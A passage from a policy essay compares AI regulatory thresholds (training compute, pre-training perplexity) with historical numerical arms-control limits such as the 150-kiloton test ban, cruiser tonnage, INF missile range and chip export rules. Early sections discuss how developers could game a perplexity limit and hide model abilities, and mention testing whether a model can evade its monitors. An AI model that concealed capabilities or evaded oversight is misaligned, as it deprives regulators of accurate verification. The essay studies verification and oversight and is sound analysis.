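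Replacing compute with perplexity would therefore fix one problem but worsen another, because a perplexity limit would ignore reinforcement learning. California's compute threshold explicitly counts it, and the Commission's counts at least part of it. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a developer stuck at the limit could use the time to look for better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, because competitors could steal the unused methods, or the developer could apply them all at once when the limit rose.

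### Who could check the loss

Larsen and colleagues show how easily a developer could game the measure. A company could train an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible score.

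Any auditor would notice that trick, but others would be harder to judge. A company might change how it divides text into tokens, or train its model to predict several tokens at once, and could have good engineering reasons for either. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. People also dispute what belongs in a compute count, but avoiding a letter would not hide 10²⁶ operations.

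Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with a figure from Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues believe a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. It would presumably have to stay secret, since a company that knew its contents could raise its measured loss by keeping similar text out of training.

The tester would also need the model from before reinforcement learning, a version companies seldom give to outsiders. A foreign government could not estimate the loss even roughly from satellite images, because a building's size and electricity use do not reveal it. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time, though they prefer other ways of slowing development.

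Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all the training, a direct test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

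METR has already tried something similar. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it a high level of access to judge how far AI was accelerating the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. No compute law has yet led an outside group to examine the facts as METR did, but everyone else has to trust METR, and a rival government is unlikely to.

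Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. A waiting period in days is simple, but someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier and confirm from the company's own logs that none of its engineers had used one early.

### A definition that does not depend on efficiency

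Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report describes the feared property itself, the ability to identify, select and engage a target without a human operating the system. Because the description contains no number, nobody has to revise it when training becomes more efficient. Suppose engineers train target-recognition software with 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold, and install it on a cheap drone. If the drone can find and kill people unaided, the description covers it just as it would cover a much more expensive weapon.

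But the only way to establish that property is to learn what the weapon's software and settings allow. AI regulators using capability tests and audits of training code would have to answer much the same question about a model as the one in paragraph 25 about a weapon, and they would need similar access. The European Commission already faces this task when it considers designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP.

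Paragraph 25 can also drift from its purpose. Many of the governments that wanted it were worried about losing human control over killing. But a weapon that cannot fire without an operator's approval probably stays outside the definition, even if the operator approves a target proposed by software every five seconds. As the software becomes faster, the human role could shrink to almost nothing without changing the weapon's classification. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, but changing the words of paragraph 25 would require the consent of every government that had argued over them.

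## What earlier numerical limits on weapons and chips show

Governments put numerical limits in arms agreements long before anyone measured compute in FLOP. They have limited the weight of warships, the range of missiles and the size of nuclear explosions, and more recently the speed of chips sold abroad. They then had to find out what others had built, tested or sold, often without being allowed to inspect it.

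### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the superpowers kept testing intensively underground, as a participant in the later talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. From 31 March 1976, it barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of about 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

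In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude that the 150-kiloton limit was most likely chosen because it interfered least with American weapons. By their account, the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the proposal to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits, so the choice had little to do with what instruments could measure. The late starting date also gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads first.

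The negotiators still had to decide what counted as a test. The treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, so a companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to them. Otherwise either government could have passed off a weapon test as excavation. A protocol of 1990 treats several explosions as one test, and adds up their yields, if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. Compute rules need a similar decision about which training runs to add together, but they can't base it on time or distance, because two runs months apart can contribute to the same model.

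Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision later known as the "whoops" clause.

### One magnitude, two yields

The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites and relied on seismic waves. The fastest of these, P waves, pass through the body of the Earth and reach stations thousands of kilometres away. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, gives the formula for magnitude:

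mb = log (A/T) + B

A is the size of the largest P wave in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for the station's distance from the explosion. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as large adds 1 to the magnitude. Analysts average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield.

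Most of the explosions the Americans could use for this were their own, in Nevada. The upper mantle there is unusually hot, and hot rock weakens P waves. The mantle under Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, is cooler, so a bomb exploded there produces a stronger signal at distant stations than an identical bomb in Nevada.

Seismologists later obtained enough data for a separate formula at each site. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives both, for yields (W, in kilotons) below 150:

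Nevada: mb = 0.86 log W + 3.87

East Kazakhstan: mb = 0.77 log W + 4.45

Suppose the stations report a magnitude of 5.7:

Nevada: log W = (5.7 − 3.87) / 0.86 ≈ 2.13, so W ≈ 134 kilotons

East Kazakhstan: log W = (5.7 − 4.45) / 0.77 ≈ 1.62, so W ≈ 42 kilotons

The same seismic reading indicates a bomb three times as large in Nevada as in Kazakhstan. American officials had seen a similar error in 1965, when the formula for Nevada tests put an 80-kiloton US explosion on an Alaskan island at 300 kilotons.

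During the dispute over Soviet compliance, analysts did not have the Kazakhstan formula. They subtracted a correction from each Soviet magnitude and used the Nevada formula on what was left. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the version for large explosions as log W = 1.25 mb − 4.95. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2, which this formula converts as follows:

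| Correction | Where it comes from | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| None | Treating Kazakhstan like Nevada | 631 |
| 0.2 | US government, from 1977 | 355 |
| 0.35 | Calculations cited by the Office of Technology Assessment | 230 |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | 173 |

A difference of a quarter of a unit of magnitude thus separates a test at more than twice the limit from one that might be within the margin of error. The estimated yield also depends on the formula. The calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment cites use a correction of 0.35 but put the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 140 and 176 kilotons, with an average of about 153.

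### Accusations and a joint experiment

As soon as the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring service began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the service's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any test. The government increased the correction several times over the next decade. Yet from 1981 until 1990 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

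Critics of the treaty also had an argument that did not depend on the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* pointed out that waves from tests in the same area pass through the same rock, so analysts can compare the tests' sizes very accurately. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the treaty took effect in practice. If the earlier explosions had been at the limit, the later ones must have exceeded it, but nobody knew whether the earlier ones had been that large. The Office of Technology Assessment noted a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and a suggestion that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from the Arctic.

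Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. Seismologists said their method was accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a government planning a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of seeing it measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of seeing it measured above 600. A constant error, such as the wrong correction for the rock, would be more useful to a government that knew about it and wanted to cheat, because the government could not control random errors.

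The obvious remedy was for the Soviet Union to disclose the yields of a few explosions so that seismologists could calibrate their readings against them. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.3. The original protocol provided for such an exchange, but only after both countries had ratified the treaty. Some US senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The data that might have reassured them were not released until June 1988.

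President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and instruments record how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The method needs access to the site and careful surveying, because a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb can shift the estimate by 50 kilotons. In August and September 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* describes the aim as comparing methods so that the two governments could agree on a verification protocol.

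According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The US government said that the test had been clearly below the limit, and both readings were within the expected error. In a September statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House still said the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX.

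The 1990 protocol allowed each side to use either method on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, or to inspect the site for tests above 35. Both sides had to agree on how to verify a test of that size before it could take place in a very large cavity, which would muffle the signal. If a country conducted fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could still measure that country's two largest tests, partly to improve its own instruments. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, after the last Soviet test on 24 October, so American teams never used these rights on a Soviet explosion.

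Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification was not the main obstacle to stricter limits, because the agencies that assessed verification also opposed further restrictions on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had taken a side in the debate and had set up its own seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. But a former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that colleagues who hoped to slow a complete test ban saw CORRTEX's inability to detect secret tests as an advantage.

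A complete ban needs no formula for estimating yield, and zero stands out, in Schelling's sense, far more than 150 kilotons does. But a complete ban is no easier to check. The Office of Technology Assessment thought monitoring would become much harder below one or two kilotons, where a government has more ways to hide an explosion. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

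### Cruisers that weighed 10,000 tons on paper

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed that no cruiser would exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches. They measured weight as "standard displacement", the weight of a ship complete, crewed and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Because fuel did not count, navies with oceans to cross could extend their ships' range without giving up guns or armour.

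A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so an outsider can estimate that weight from the dimensions of the hull. Take a cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide that sits 20 feet deep, with an underwater shape that fills half of a box of that size. Seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet per ton:

600 × 60 × 20 × 0.5 / 35 ≈ 10,300 tons

The observer then has to subtract the fuel. If the ship has 300 tons of oil on board, it is at the limit, and if its tanks are empty, it is over it. The treaty gave nobody the right to board the ship and inspect it, and governments declared their own figures.

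All five navies soon treated the limit as a target and built cruisers at or near 10,000 tons, since a smaller ship would have been at a disadvantage against one that used the whole allowance. American designers saved weight so carefully that their first cruisers under the treaty came out about 900 tons under the limit. Italy's Zara class and Japan's Myōkō class both exceeded it, the Italian ships by more than 1,000 tons. Germany, which had accepted the same limit in a 1935 agreement with Britain, declared the Admiral Hipper at 10,000 tons when it was closer to 14,000.

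In 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser Gorizia, which docked at Gibraltar for repairs. The British measured it there and found that it was about a thousand tons over the treaty weight limit. They do not seem to have made a public issue of it. Britain wanted Italy's cooperation on larger matters and had little to gain from proving a violation of that size.

The treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because of false declarations. Japan resented a ratio that allowed it fewer battleships than Britain or the United States, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. By then the limits had lasted 14 years, and a further treaty in 1930 had capped the total cruiser tonnage of the American, British and Japanese navies, though not of the French and Italian ones. Even most of the ships with falsely declared tonnages had stayed fairly close to 10,000 tons. The American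 Baltimore-class heavy cruisers, designed after the limits lapsed, displaced more than 13,000 tons.

### A missile with a declared range of 480 kilometres

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. Range hardly mattered for the missiles the treaty listed by name, because inspectors only had to count them and watch their destruction. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. The right to inspect ended in 2001.

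The treaty defined the range of new ballistic and cruise missiles differently. For a ballistic missile, it was the greatest distance the missile had flown in a test. For a cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft, it was the greatest distance the standard design could cover before running out of fuel. The cruise missile rule is harder to evade, because a government cannot comply simply by testing over short distances. But it is also harder to check, because an outsider who watches a missile fly 400 kilometres does not know how much fuel was left.

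In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a prohibited cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 from a mobile one. The treaty permitted flights that long from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Only someone who knew that both sets of tests had used the same missile could see a violation, and the US government did not publish the data others needed to judge this.

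Russia responded in January 2019 by displaying the missile's launch container near Moscow and declaring a maximum range of 480 kilometres. Officers said this was ten kilometres less than the range of an older model because the missile carried a heavier warhead. American officials stayed away, arguing correctly that a container could not show how far the missile flew. The declared range was 4 per cent below the limit, just as the training run of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP was 4 per cent below the European threshold. In both cases, checking the figure required information that outsiders could not see.

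The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 kilometres the same month. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the missile has a far longer range than Russia declared, although engineers may have changed it after 2019.

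### Chips sold just under the line

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. One was a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processed. The other was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This speed matters because developers divide large training runs among thousands of chips, which lose time waiting for one another's results.

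Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its interconnect transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Performance score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Rule of October 2022 | Rule of October 2023 |
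|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed | No licence needed at first |

Nobody disputed these numbers, which were on the datasheet and which any buyer could test. The A800 complied with the rule as written. The rule was weak because a manufacturer could cheaply reduce the interconnect speed and preserve most of the chip's usefulness to the buyer. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a faster chip whose interconnect Nvidia had also slowed, and that its engineers arranged the work so that the chips spent less time idle.

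After a year the department dropped the interconnect condition, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre to stop buyers from assembling the same power from smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just under a lower threshold of 2,400. Its fast memory and interconnect made it useful for inference. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it anyway, and a few months later agreed to grant such licences.

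Each revision closed one gap and gave engineers a new limit to design for. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would control the new chip the next day. A regulator who does that is in effect applying a standard again, using the number as a first guess at which chips the standard covers.

### Numbers inside the cluster munition definition

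A cluster munition scatters small bombs over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. When the parties to the CCW could not reach consensus on negotiating a ban, Norway started separate talks in 2007. More than 100 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

The definition covers munitions "designed to" release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. It leaves out a weapon only if it passes all of these tests:

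- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each of them weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it

Anyone who can open the casing can check the count and the weight. Each limit also rules out some weapons that the other would allow. Britain had a helicopter rocket that carried nine small bomblets, which would have met the limit on number but not the one on weight, because each bomblet weighed far less than four kilograms. A manufacturer could comply by using a few heavy submunitions, but such a weapon could not scatter hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, which was what the negotiators wanted to prevent.

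The negotiators chose features that inspectors could find in a warehouse over a limit on the share of submunitions that fail to explode. The failure rate was more closely related to the harm, and some governments favoured a limit of 1 per cent. But it depends on the ground, the angle of impact and the age of the weapon. The M85, a submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, had failed about 1 per cent of the time in tests, yet clearance teams in southern Lebanon found failure rates of around 10 per cent after the 2006 war.

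The phrase "designed to" caused less trouble in the Convention on Cluster Munitions than in Geneva. A casing full of bomblets has no other plausible purpose than scattering them, so the object itself shows what it was designed to do. The convention has no inspectors and relies on annual reports and questions between governments. By the end of 2023, its parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Lithuania withdrew in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

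Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions, each of which searches the ground with its own sensors and fires at a vehicle it detects. The convention permits the shell partly because its submunitions can find their own targets, which is the third test on the list. In 2008 states treated that ability as a safeguard against indiscriminate attack, but six years later, in the talks on autonomous weapons, they began discussing whether to restrict it.

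### When a number worked

None of these limits ended disputes, but the numbers usually narrowed them. Governments argued over whether a test was 150 kilotons or 300, and whether a cruiser was 1,000 tons too heavy. Whether they could settle such an argument depended on the conditions in this table. The table also includes the two modern rules.

| Limit | Agreed way to measure | Access for outsiders | Cost of getting under the line | Way to revise it |
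|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 150 kt | Disputed until 1990 | From 1988 | High | Amendment |
| Cruisers, 10,000 tons | Yes | None | High | New treaties |
| Missiles, 500 km | Yes, on paper | Ended in 2001 | Low for a false declaration | Amendment |
| Chip interconnect, 600 GB/s | Yes | Anyone with a chip | Low | Agency rule, within a year |
| Cluster munitions, count and weight | Yes | Limited, but the object is simple | High | Amendment |
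| Training compute, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU | Partly | The Commission, on request | Falling | Delegated act |
| Weapon autonomy, paragraph 25 | No | None | Often one software setting | Consensus |

An agreed formula is of little use without the data it requires. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range precisely, but the United States and Russia still could not agree on the range of the 9M729, because Russia would not let the United States establish how much fuel it held. Seismologists had plenty of readings from Soviet nuclear tests but needed a few known yields to interpret them. Brief access to a Soviet test site in 1988 therefore did more for verification than another decade of distant measurements could have.

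A numerical limit restrains people only if complying with it means giving up some of the capability the rule is meant to limit. The chip rule met every other condition, but its first version failed because it did not meet this one. Designers of a 10,000-ton cruiser had to give up armour, speed or guns, so even a ship built exactly to the limit was weaker than an unrestricted one. Nvidia, by contrast, gave up something whose loss its customers could largely work around.

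A procedure for revising a numerical limit helps against designs that legally avoid it, but not against false declarations. It works better for a regulator than in a treaty, because the Commerce Department could rewrite its own rule, while a treaty party that benefits from a gap can refuse to close it. None of this stops a government that has decided to leave a treaty, as Japan did.

Training compute can be measured fairly well. The European Commission has published rules for counting it, though California has not. Estimates of training compute have not been calibrated, but they could be. In the earlier estimate from public information, the highest figure was nine times the lowest, and a factor of three came from not knowing how efficiently the chips ran. If a developer disclosed its efficiency on a few past runs, and later runs were similar, the range would shrink to a factor of three. Two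 governments could also measure one training run together, as was done with one explosion at each test site.

The threshold is weak because developers may lose less capability by staying under it as training becomes more efficient. In 2023 a developer that cut its training compute tenfold could expect a much weaker model. If efficiency keeps improving at the recent rate, it will make up for that loss in roughly two years, and the threshold will be more like the limit on interconnect speed than the limit on a cruiser's weight. The Commission can keep revising its threshold, as the Commerce Department revised its limits. Revising a treaty that banned larger training runs would require every party's consent, unless its drafters gave that power to another body in advance.

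So far, states have no agreed test for weapon autonomy, and outsiders have no right to examine the software. An owner may also be able to change a weapon's classification with one setting and change it back in wartime. The cluster munition definition suggests a partial remedy of restricting features that someone can see and count, such as how long a weapon can stay in the air or how many submunitions it releases. These restrictions would limit the harm an autonomous weapon could do, but because they don't measure autonomy, they would also cover some weapons that a human controls throughout.
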